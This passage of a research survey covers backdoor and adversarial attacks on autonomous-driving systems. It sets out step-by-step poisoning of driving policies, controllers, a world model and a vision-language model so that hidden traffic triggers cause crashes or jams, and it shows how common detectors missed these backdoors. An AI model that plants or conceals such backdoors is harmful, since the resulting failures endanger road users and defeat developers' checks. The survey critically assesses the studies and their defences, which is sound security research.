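KG-ASG also uses "attribution" differently from Xiao and colleagues. It identifies which vehicle caused the crash, and in 92.2% of scenes that was the intended vehicle, with no other collision or rule violation. This doesn't establish that the victim drove badly. The supporting vehicles are there to block the victim's escape routes, and each retry can block more of them, so some victims may have had no way to avoid the crash. Putting a careful-driver model in the victim's place in the same 500 scenes would show how many victims couldn't have avoided it.

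## Can a policy be trained to fail on a hidden signal?

To attack a clean policy with an adversarial vehicle, an attacker has to find a weakness left by ordinary training. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the policy's training data or rewards, and later activates it with a trigger, such as a particular manoeuvre by nearby cars.

A useful backdoor must make the policy fail reliably when the trigger is present but otherwise let it drive about as well as a clean one, or the developer will reject it. Ordinary tests check only how the policy drives without the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one drive out of 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 test drives has only about a 10% chance of encountering it.

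### Who could plant a backdoor?

*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) assumes that the developer pays another company to train the policy, and that an attacker at that company controls the whole training process, including the rewards. An attacker with that much control can plant almost any behaviour, but the developer is then in effect buying the policy from a hostile supplier.

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume a weaker attacker, who can alter the training data but doesn't know the learning algorithm and can't interfere with training. They suggest that the attacker could work for a company that labels driving data, and point out that two well-known datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit an outside firm with their labels. This is only partly convincing, because a labeller typically marks where other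 vehicles are, whereas this attack also changes the victim's recorded actions and rewards and adds whole drives. Someone who supplies complete driving logs would be better placed to carry it out.

In a third version, the attacker breaks into the data recorders of a manufacturer's test cars or corrupts data from an outside supplier. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker, who changes recorded values only slightly but has to know how the manufacturer will use the data and how the car responds to commands.

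The attacker may not need to alter much data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack on robots that handle objects. It takes over a robot's whole movement after poisoning 1% of the training examples, compared with the 10% that Chen and colleagues poisoned.

A developer could also inherit a backdoor from a model that someone else trained. *BadDreamer* (2026) plants one in a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. The attacker fine-tunes the model on clips in which a physical trigger appears in the early frames but not later ones. When the trigger appears, the model leaves a rider out of its prediction, and a planner that relies on that prediction may drive towards the rider. Testing the planner on its own would not reveal the fault.

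None of the three main studies reports a backdoor in a commercial car. They show what an attacker could do with access to the training or tuning data, but not how easily anyone could get that access.

### Why use other cars as the trigger?

Many earlier backdoors used a pattern in the camera image. On a real object, such a pattern looks different as the angle, distance and light change, so the car may fail to recognise it.

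An attacker can make a visual trigger more selective by combining it with another signal. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the backdoor in a vision-language model activates only when particular graffiti and a phrase that mixes languages appear together. This should make accidental activation less likely, but the attacker then has to control the text the model receives as well as what its cameras capture.

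Using the movements of nearby cars as the signal avoids much of the problem with images. A self-driving car's software already has to track other vehicles from any angle and in any light, so the same manoeuvre should produce similar position and speed values each time.

### An early attack that needed memory

Yu and Liu's trigger was a short sequence of lane and speed changes by one nearby car. An earlier backdoor, Stop-and-Go, used the positions and speeds of cars at a single instant. A sequence is harder to find by accident, but the policy must keep some record of previous steps to recognise it.

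The victim policy chose between five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, from the positions, speeds and headings of up to six other vehicles. Its normal reward penalised crashes and short headways. In 30% of training drives, the simulator searched for a car in a suitable position and made it perform the trigger manoeuvre. For a limited time afterwards, the policy received a different reward for crashing and for getting close to the car ahead. The researchers kept this reward similar in size to the normal one to make the tampering less obvious.

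They compared three networks. The first had a recurrent memory, which carries information from step to step. The second used attention, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most. The third used both. The table shows how often the trigger led to a crash within the intended period.

| Scenario | Attention only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two different triggers | 4–5% | 33–39% | 100% |
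| Overtaking on a two-way road | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 31% | 79% | 98.5% |

The combined network crashed an average of 1.8 to 4.4 seconds after the trigger. It also drove best overall without a backdoor, so the abilities that helped it interpret traffic also helped it learn the trigger. Adding a backdoor changed its average reward in ordinary drives by at most 3.1%.

Yu and Liu didn't test a clean policy against the same manoeuvres, so they didn't measure how dangerous the manoeuvres were in themselves. On the highway, the attention-only network provides a partial check, because it rarely crashed after the same triggers. The roundabout result is less clear, because even the clean combined network crashed in 20% of ordinary drives there.

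The researchers also tried two detection methods from image recognition, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for poisoned examples that cause unusual activity inside the network. Neither could separate 494 poisoned samples from about 23,500 clean ones. Both the trigger and the harmful response were spread over several steps that each looked ordinary, whereas an image backdoor links one altered picture to one wrong label.

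### Describing a manoeuvre in temporal logic

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to triggers that involve several cars. Working out every position by hand would be slow, so they used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. For example, the rule

$$\Phi=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\,\mathrm{reach}_i(R_i)$$

means that each of $m$ cars must enter its own region $R_i$ at some point between times $t_i^s$ and $t_i^e$. The symbol $\mathbf{F}$ stands for "eventually", and $\bigwedge$ means that all the cars must comply. A program can give each manoeuvre a score, which is positive if the manoeuvre satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. The attack then works as follows:

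1. The attacker writes a rule for the trigger, such as two cars passing the victim at the same time.
2. Simple driving programs control the attacking cars in a simulator, while the scoring program checks the result. If the score isn't positive, the search changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again.
3. The attacker adds successful manoeuvres to the training data, replaces the victim's correct action with a sudden left turn or hard braking, and changes the reward to favour it.
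4. The attacker also adds manoeuvres that resemble the trigger but clearly break the rule, and leaves the victim's correct actions in place.

The last step, negative training, was essential. It cut the victim's failure rate from 78–100% to 0–13% in drives where traffic only resembled the trigger, for instance when one car passed instead of two. However, the attacker adds as many of these near misses as poisoned drives, so the total tampering is about twice the 10% poisoning rate that the study reports.

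The victim policies learned by offline reinforcement learning, from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of by trial and error. Chen and colleagues tested them in the MetaDrive simulator on routes of three difficulty levels. The next table gives the share of drives in which the main victim policy, trained with the COptiDICE algorithm, failed to reach its destination. The harmful action was a sudden left turn, and the ranges cover three triggers, each involving two cars.

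| Route | Clean policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

The simplest trigger, two cars passing together, caused failure in every drive on all three routes. The most complex trigger caused failure in 90% of drives on the easy route but only 56% on the hard one. Failures include any drive that didn't reach the destination, so not all were collisions. Chen and colleagues don't report how a clean policy performs in the trigger traffic, but the low failure rates with similar traffic suggest that the traffic itself wasn't the main cause.

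The claim that the attack works on every algorithm is too strong. On the hard route, a policy trained by imitation failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it. A policy trained with BCQ, another offline algorithm, failed in 78% of drives with the trigger. But it also failed in 37% of drives without the trigger, compared with 0% for a clean policy, so a developer might well have rejected it.

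Two versions of the victim policy were designed for safer driving. One learned by imitating only drives with few safety violations. The poisoned drives were short and had few recorded violations, so they passed this filter, and the policy failed in 71–92% of drives with the trigger. The other, a constrained decision transformer, failed in 65–73% of drives with the trigger and 15–34% without it. Chen and colleagues suspect that randomness in the transformer's choice of actions sometimes prevented failure.

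They also tried two defences during training, using the trigger in which two cars pass together:

- Trajectory smoothing averages neighbouring actions in the training data to remove sudden changes. When the harmful action was braking, the failure rate fell from 100% to 21–31%. When it was a left turn, it stayed at 100%.
- DP-SGD limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds random noise to each update. The failure rate stayed at 100% for both actions, probably because the poisoned examples didn't produce unusually large updates.

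### How rare is the trigger in real traffic?

A common trigger will make the car start failing before the attacker wants it to. Chen and colleagues looked for their triggers in NGSIM, a collection of American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006. Each trigger occurred between 0.065 and 0.13 times per 100 ordinary passing events.

A car in daily use would encounter this trigger often, although the paper describes it as uncommon. If other vehicles pass the car 100 times a day, a trigger that occurs in 0.13% of passes will appear about once every eight days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter it about 130 times a day. The resulting accidents might lead investigators to the backdoor, but they would also hurt people without any further action by the attacker.

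The policy may also learn a broader trigger than intended. Chen and colleagues tried to limit one trigger to cars passing at a speed of 60, but it worked from 25 to 80 mph, and extra negative training didn't help. The main victim policies seem to receive only the current observation, with no memory of earlier steps. They may respond to the arrangement of cars at one moment rather than to the whole manoeuvre, and that arrangement can look much the same at different speeds.

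The attack survived simulated fog and rain, but the victim received distances and speeds directly from the simulator, not from real sensors. Chen and colleagues leave physical tests to future work. Some of their figures also need checking, because the results for one passing car on the medium and hard routes are identical to those for two, and one table appears to swap some of the medium and hard results. The evidence that such backdoors are possible is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

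### A backdoor in a conventional controller

BADControl puts the backdoor in a much simpler part of the car, a conventional feedback controller. Luis Burbano and his colleagues attacked controllers for lane keeping and for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

One was a PID controller. If $e_k$ is the error at step $k$, such as the difference between the actual and intended gap, and $T_s$ is the time between steps, the controller's command is

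$$u_k=K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_iT_s+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

One controller was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and three numbers, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, determine how it behaves. The other was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each of several measurements by a fixed number and adds the results. A designer chooses these multipliers to keep both the errors and the control effort small.

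Neither controller is a neural network, but engineers can calculate the numbers in each from recordings of how a car responds to commands. An attacker who alters the recordings can therefore change the controller. Burbano and colleagues made it overreact to one particular rhythm, because the developer would notice a controller that performed worse in general.

### How one rhythm can cause a crash

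Suppose the lead car repeatedly speeds up and slows down in a smooth wave. After a while, the speed of the car behind varies at the same frequency, but with a different amplitude and some delay. The gain is the following car's amplitude divided by the lead car's, and the frequency response describes the gain and delay at every frequency. The following car reduces these speed changes when the gain is below 1 and amplifies them when it is above 1.

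For example, if the lead car's speed varies by 2 m/s either side of its average in a cycle of about 12.5 seconds, the car moves up to 4 metres ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the gain is 3, the follower's speed varies by 6 m/s and its position by 12 metres. When the two cars' movements are exactly opposite, the gap shrinks by as much as 16 metres, enough to cause a crash if the cars started 15 metres apart. With a gain just below 1 and little delay, the gap would hardly change.

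The attacker tries to maximise the highest gain at any frequency, known as the $H_\infty$ norm:

$$\|G\|_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\,\sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

Here $\omega$ is the frequency, $G$ is the frequency response of the car and controller together, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest amplification when there are several inputs and outputs. The attacker applies repeated gradient steps, as in PGD, to the tuning data instead of the live observation. No value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, only a set share of the values may change, and the controller must remain stable, meaning that it still settles after an ordinary disturbance.

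Very small changes to the data can be enough. In one lane-keeping test, Burbano and colleagues altered 10% of the data by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, and the highest gain rose from 1 to about 2.5.

### Crashes and lane departures

The cruise-control tests in CARLA used three cars in a line. The attacker drove in front, an ordinary car with a clean controller followed, and the victim came last. The middle car copied the attacker's changes in speed, which passed the pattern on to the victim. This let the attacker cause a collision between the other two cars without being hit.

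In one example, the victim was still braking after the middle car began to accelerate, and later sped up to 100 km/h when it should have slowed down. The victim then hit the middle car with a speed difference of about 19 km/h.

| Controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes, clean controller | Crashes, backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
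| LQR | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The 100% crash rate therefore applies only to the more aggressive manoeuvres, which other drivers would probably notice if someone repeated them. The cars were also only 15 or 20 metres apart at 72 to 104 km/h, a headway of half a second to one second. The victim would have had far more room at the 2-second headway that Kuutti and colleagues used. The victim also had no separate system to prevent a collision. However, the clean controllers did not crash under the same conditions, so the backdoor accounts for the difference.

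The attacker didn't need to drive precisely. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the manoeuvre had no effect on the number of crashes, and 60% of the crashes still happened with errors of up to 1 m/s². This tolerance helps an attacker, but it also means ordinary traffic that moves in a similar pattern might set off the backdoor.

The lane-keeping attack would place patches at intervals along the road, so that the car's estimate of its position in the lane shifts from side to side as it passes them. The backdoored PID controller let 62% of the car's width (about 1.3 metres) cross the lane boundary, and the backdoored LQR controller let 43% (about 0.9 metres) cross. With the clean controllers, the figure was 0%, partly because the researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to make a clean car touch the line.

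Burbano and colleagues also tested the cruise-control attack on two small robots travelling at 1 m/s. When the lead robot changed its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the robot behind it crashed in half of the runs. With changes of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, it crashed in every run. It never crashed with a clean controller. The attack therefore works with real motors and a real LiDAR sensor, although the researchers installed the backdoored controller themselves and didn't need to get it past a manufacturer's checks.

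### Why a search for crashes missed it

A developer could look for a backdoor with a falsification tool, which searches for situations in which a system fails. Burbano and colleagues used one called Acero to control the lead car and try to make the victim hit the car in the middle. They ran it 30 times against each controller, for over 15 hours each. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller.

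Acero simulates possible actions at each step and picks the one that most reduces the time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. The trigger requires the time to collision to rise before it falls sharply, so a search that always takes the best immediate step will rarely find such a manoeuvre.

Some searches might still succeed. Kuutti and colleagues trained an adversarial vehicle that learned to speed away, let the follower catch up, and then brake, which also increases the danger only later. Nobody has reported using such an attacker against BADControl. Engineers could also calculate or measure the controller's gain at each frequency, a standard check in control engineering. The backdoored LQR cruise controller's highest gain was about 5.2, which would probably have made them suspicious even without a crash.

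### Two ways to tune the controller safely

Burbano and colleagues first tested regularisation, a defence that adds a penalty for large parameter values during tuning. For a PID controller, the penalty is $\lambda(K_p^2+K_i^2+K_d^2)$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The table shows the highest gain of each poisoned controller, converted from decibels.

| Controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
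|---|---|---|
| PID, cruise control | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| LQR, cruise control | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PID, lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR, lane keeping | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The penalty did nothing for the LQR cruise controller, because in that method it applies to intermediate quantities and not to the controller's final numbers. A very strong penalty pushes all three of a PID controller's numbers to zero, which removes the backdoor but also disables the controller. Burbano and colleagues report the lowest gain they found across a range of penalties, but not how well the cars followed traffic at those settings.

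The second defence, robust optimisation, limits the highest gain directly. It looks for the controller that performs best on the recorded data, provided that the gain stays below a limit $\gamma$ for every version of the data within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded one. There are infinitely many such versions, each with its own condition, but the matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, reduces these conditions to a single one that standard software can handle.

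In simulation, this removed the peak from the LQR cruise controller's response, leaving it close to that of a clean controller, and the attacker could no longer cause crashes. The defence has a mathematical guarantee only if the defender's $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the attacker's changes. The guarantee covers only the gain of a simplified linear model of the car, so a crash is still possible if the real car behaves differently or the lead car brakes too hard.

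## How can an attacker stop a car or jam a road?

An attacker can jam a road without causing a crash. In dense traffic, one car that brakes too hard can start a stop-and-go wave that spreads through the cars behind it. On a quieter road, an attacker can make a self-driving car stop by leaving a harmless object where the car's software will treat it as an obstacle.

### How small speed changes grow

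The gain that made BADControl's cruise controllers crash also causes many traffic jams. If each car's speed varies slightly more than the speed of the car ahead, a small change grows from car to car. Suppose traffic moves at 3.8 m/s on average, the first car's speed varies by 0.5 m/s above and below that, and every driver behind has a gain of 1.1. The speed of the twentieth car behind then varies by 0.5 × 1.1²⁰, or about 3.4 m/s, so it almost stops in every cycle. With a gain of 0.9, its speed would vary by only 0.06 m/s.

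Human drivers amplify speed changes because they react late. By the time a driver notices that the car ahead has slowed, the gap has shrunk, so the driver brakes harder than the car ahead did.

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments with real cars. Sugiyama and colleagues spaced drivers evenly around a circular track and asked them to drive at the same constant speed. Nothing blocked the track, but small differences in speed soon grew into waves of stopping and starting. Stern and colleagues later removed such waves by controlling just one of the cars.

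One car can do this by absorbing speed changes. In the example above, 20 human drivers multiply a change by 6.7. If one controlled car joins them in a ring, it needs a gain below about 0.15 for the wave to shrink on each lap. Stern and colleagues used a simple controller based on a traffic model. Flow, a later simulation framework, instead trains the car by reinforcement learning, which also works on more complicated roads.

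### A backdoor that restarts the waves

Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a policy of this kind. They simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring 230 metres long, using SUMO for the traffic and a standard car-following formula for the human drivers. Waves formed within the first 100 seconds. When the researchers switched on the clean policy in one self-driving car, it removed the waves in about 50 seconds. After that, the vehicles kept nearly even gaps and drove at about 3.8 m/s.

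The policy had learned from a reward that covers all $n$ vehicles on the ring. With $v_{i,t}$ for the speed of vehicle $i$ at step $t$, $v_{\text{des}}$ for the desired speed and $m$ for the largest possible speed change in one step, the reward is

$$r_t=\frac{1}{v_{\text{des}}}\left[v_{\text{des}}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_{\text{des}}-v_{i,t+1})^2}\,\right]^+ +\frac{1}{m}\left[m-\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_{i,t+1}-v_{i,t})^2}\,\right]^+$$

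where $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The left part rewards driving at the desired speed, and the right part rewards keeping speeds steady. If every vehicle stood still, the left part would be 0 and the right part 1, so a complete jam would still earn half the maximum.

The attacker plants the backdoor by retraining the clean policy on 80,000 of that policy's ordinary decisions plus 800 poisoned ones, then gives the altered policy to its user. The trigger is a particular combination of the victim's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between the two cars. An attacker who drives the car ahead can produce that combination by slowing down slightly.

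For the congestion attack, Wang and colleagues looked for moments when the victim was moving fast for the traffic and had another car close behind. If the victim brakes sharply then, the driver behind has to brake even more sharply. They also trained the victim to speed up again once it was slow and had room ahead, which completes the wave.

In one run, the attacker slowed to 3.64 m/s. The backdoored policy braked at 2.1 m/s², while the clean policy accelerated gently at 0.18 m/s². Five seconds later, the victim sped up again. About 20 seconds after that, the waves had returned and some cars were stopping completely. The same manoeuvre caused no congestion when the clean policy was driving.

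The wave is hard to trace because it moves away from the attacker, and drivers farther back would see an ordinary jam with no obvious cause. But this ring also jams without a self-driving car, so the attack mostly took away the benefit of the clean policy. On an open road with lighter traffic, where drivers don't amplify each other's braking as much, the same wave might die out. Wang and colleagues tested the congestion attack only on the one-lane ring and gave no success rate.

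### The crash variant

Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to hit the car ahead. They call this an insurance attack because many countries blame the driver behind, so an attacker in the car ahead could claim compensation.

In one example, the victim was travelling at 3.99 m/s and the attacker, 2.17 metres ahead, at 2.23 m/s. The victim could have avoided a collision by braking gently, at about 0.7 m/s². The clean policy braked at 2.98 m/s² and didn't crash, but the backdoored policy accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the attacker a second later. The attack worked in all 20 simulations the researchers ran with different starting conditions.

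At these speeds, the cars collided with a speed difference of only about 9 km/h, but both stopped afterward and brought the entire ring to a halt. The crash variant therefore blocked the road more completely than the congestion attack.

Wang and colleagues then added a second lane with another 21 vehicles and tried only the crash variant in this setup. The victim now observed the cars ahead and behind in both lanes, and the clean policy had learned to smooth traffic by changing lanes rapidly. When the attacker slowed to 1.81 m/s, the victim hit it a second later. Traffic in that lane stopped, and stop-and-go waves formed in the other.

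The victim accelerated at just 0.09 m/s² in this crash, although the poisoned examples specified 0.69 m/s². The policy had learned the harmful action imprecisely, but at such a short distance, failing to brake was enough to cause a collision. The clean policy avoided the crash by braking at 0.98 m/s².

Wang and colleagues repeated the one-lane crash test with regularisation to check whether overfitting had made the policy easy to corrupt. The victim still crashed. They tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might still help.

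### Hiding the trigger in ordinary traffic

A trigger that looks unusual in the training data would be easy to find. Wang and colleagues therefore checked each one with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset, relative to how the data normally varies. With $x$ for the trigger, $\bar{x}$ for the average ordinary observation and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the ordinary data, the distance is

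$$\mathsf{d}(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

The covariance matrix matters because gaps and speeds vary together. A gap of 2 metres may be common at walking pace, and a speed of 4 m/s may be common with a longer gap, but a 2-metre gap at 4 m/s could still be unusual.

A trigger qualified only if it was no farther from the average than 99% of the ordinary data. On the one-lane ring, that limit was 26.98. The congestion trigger scored 15.48 and the crash trigger 8.8. The limit excludes only the most unusual 1% of observations, so a trigger can pass and still be uncommon.

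A trigger that resembles ordinary traffic is more likely to occur by accident. Wang and colleagues compared the clean and backdoored policies in three 400-second runs without the attacker's manoeuvre. The clean policy earned an average total reward of 469.2 and the backdoored policy 468.2, a loss of about 0.2%, and they put the largest loss at 1%. The runs total 20 minutes, which is too short to show how often the trigger would appear in daily driving. The reward is also only a rough measure of traffic flow, since stationary cars still earn half of it.

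Wang and colleagues tried to find the poisoned examples with spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two methods that later failed against Yu and Liu's backdoor. In the spectral-signature test, the poisoned examples fell inside the range of the ordinary ones. Activation clustering sorts the network's activity into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned examples. A score for how well two groups fit the data was 0.75 with the poisoned examples and 0.74 without them, a difference too small to be a useful warning.

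Both methods also require access to the poisoned training data. In this attack, the user receives only the finished policy, so they might not be able to run either method.

### From one car to many

Small changes can also spread as collisions. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, calculated how many cars would join a pile-up if an attacker had falsified their speedometers or delayed their brake lights. The model mainly describes human drivers. It has a line of cars with equal gaps $b$ and equal speeds $v$, and in effect assumes that something stops the first car dead. Each driver begins to brake one reaction time $\delta$ after the driver ahead. With $\mu$ for the friction coefficient and $g$ for gravity, the number of cars that crash, $\lambda$, is limited by

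$$\lambda<\frac{v^2/(2\mu g)}{b-v\delta}$$

The top of the fraction is the braking distance, and the bottom is the gap left after the driver has reacted. The pile-up grows very quickly as that gap approaches zero.

At 130 km/h, with 72-metre gaps and a 1.5-second reaction time, the limit is about five cars. If the attacker delays the brake lights by 0.4 seconds, the limit rises to more than 25. Speedometers that cause everyone to drive 30 km/h too fast have about the same effect. However, the formula applies the change to every car in the line, so the attacker would have to tamper with all of them. A self-driving car that reacts in half a second would also have far more of its gap left for braking.

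*Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that research on sensor attacks concentrates on the victim car and neglects the traffic around it. Researchers have simulated the wider effects of attacks on the messages that connected cars send each other, and found that false or delayed messages could cause unnecessary delays, abrupt speed changes and rear-end collisions.

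Li and colleagues propose similar simulations of sensor attacks, with driving software running inside a traffic simulator such as SUMO. They expect jamming and forgery to affect traffic differently. A car can usually detect jamming and warn the driver, who takes over for a while. A forged distance triggers no warning, so the car keeps responding to it. A robotaxi has no driver to take over in either case.

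A slight error in a car's measured distance could therefore make it brake a little too hard and start a wave. This is plausible, but a simulated ring and a formula for pile-ups are weak evidence that such a wave would jam a real road network.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

An attacker can block a particular street without using a wave or a backdoor. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built a tool called PlanFuzz to automatically find situations in which driving software stops or gives up a manoeuvre because of something that shouldn't matter, such as a cardboard box beside the road.

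Wan and colleagues tested three planners, two from Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and one from Autoware, another open-source driving system. These planners decide whether a car keeps driving, stops or changes lanes. All three consist of hand-written rules. The team chose them because it regarded learned planners as too experimental for real roads at the time, so the results don't directly measure the weaknesses of learned driving policies.

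Apollo's planner, for example, can make this mistake because it adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to any stationary object beside a lane when it checks whether the lane is wide enough. If there are objects at both edges, a lane 2.7 metres wide has 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres left. The software sets the car's width at 2.11 metres, so it treats the lane as blocked, although nothing is in it. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and doesn't start again. Autoware has a similar rule with a buffer of 1.2 metres, so it can make the same mistake on much wider roads.

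PlanFuzz searches for such cases as follows:

1. The developer supplies recordings of the planner's inputs from situations in which the car should keep going. Wan and colleagues recorded 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection.
2. The developer also states a planning invariant, a rule about when the planner should continue. For example, if every stationary object is off the road, the car shouldn't stop.
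3. The tool adds objects, vehicles or pedestrians at random. If one of them breaks the conditions of the invariant, the tool moves it to the nearest place that satisfies them.
4. The planner runs on the altered input, and the tool calculates how close its code came to the decision to stop. In the lane example, this depends on the difference between the remaining width and the width of the car.
5. The tool keeps the cases that came closest, varies and combines them, and tries again until the planner stops or the search no longer makes progress.

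The planner receives the exact position and size of every object, so a perception error can't explain the result. Finding a flaw with PlanFuzz requires the planner's source code, but someone who learns of the flaw can exploit it using ordinary objects, without access to the car.

The tool found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the seven were still present in Apollo 6.0, the latest version at the time.

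| Planner | Situation | What sets off the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Another vehicle that isn't in the target lane | Car never changes lane |
| Apollo | Passing a parked vehicle (two flaws) | Objects or vehicles that don't block the way | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Intersection with traffic lights (two flaws) | Pedestrian standing nearby or walking away | Permanent or emergency stop |
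| Apollo | Intersection with stop signs | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

At the stop sign, Apollo waits for traffic that arrived before it. It wrongly counts the parked bicycles as waiting traffic. Because the bicycles never leave, the car stays stopped.

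PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, or 208 seconds without its measure of how close the planner came to stopping. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz, because all the tests started from recordings in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded.

Wan and colleagues checked every case by hand and found no false alarms, but whether an object is harmless is partly a matter of judgement. Few drivers would stop for a box beside the road, but a careful driver might well slow down for someone standing next to a crosswalk. The flaws involving boxes and bicycles are therefore clearer mistakes than the two involving pedestrians.

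The researchers reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software. In one test, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and had not moved half an hour later. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a parking lot, between a cardboard box and a trash can, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware. The planner output a decision to stop in every frame. This confirms that the flaw doesn't depend on simulated sensors, but the test was open-loop, meaning that the software never controlled the car.

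The road patches of Wong and colleagues showed that attackers can also stop learned systems. Those patches required white-box access, but a cardboard box works without any computation.

### Why avoiding crashes makes blockage easier

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overly cautious settings or rules, which are much harder to fix. A smaller buffer, for example, would let the car through narrower gaps but leave less room for error when an object really is in the way.

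This follows from how developers weigh the two mistakes. Suppose a planner estimates the probability $p$ that driving on will cause a crash. A crash costs $C_{\text{crash}}$ and an unnecessary stop costs $C_{\text{stop}}$. Ignoring other costs, the planner should stop whenever

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{crash}}}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a stop, the car should stop at any risk above 0.1%. An attacker who wants to block the road then only has to make the situation look slightly dangerous. If the developer decides that a crash is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01% and the attack becomes even easier. A defence that stops the car whenever it suspects an attack also makes the car easier to stop.

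The calculation also treats every stop as equally harmful, but an attacker can choose the place where stopping does the most harm. A stop on a quiet street causes a short delay, while Wan and colleagues point out that one on a highway exit ramp could cause a rear-end collision, and one outside a fire station could hold up an emergency crew.

Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows, since a slow car needs less room. That would let a car drive slowly past two boxes instead of waiting forever. They leave the design to future work because the right buffer also depends on the road and the vehicle. They also propose detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, although ordinary rubbish could form the same arrangements.

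### Robotaxis that blocked real roads

Several robotaxi blockages in 2025 and 2026 had no reported attacker. The most widespread began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time. Groups of them stood still at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

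Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a spike in requests delayed the replies. Cars waiting for this extra safety check therefore helped block the streets.

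A delay like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60. The queue then grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Each waiting car may also obstruct others, which then need help too.

The blackout exposed a bottleneck that, although this was not an attack, an attacker could try to overload by making many cars request help at once. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, as saying the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such a backup would help whether a fire or an attacker caused the failure.

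Other blockages were smaller. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, reported that Waymo cars kept getting stuck while turning right at the same intersection. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* gives no confirmed cause but lists a software fault and the junction's layout among the possibilities. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Even a perfect planner would not have prevented that, because the cars had no power left to move.

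Human drivers have also "bullied" cautious self-driving cars on purpose, according to reports from 2016 to 2019 that Wan and colleagues cite. Waymo's cars, for example, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers exploited their timidity. Those drivers probably wanted to save a few seconds, not block the road, but a deliberate attacker would rely on the same weakness.

Remote help doesn't always get a stopped car moving. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones that weren't blocking the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

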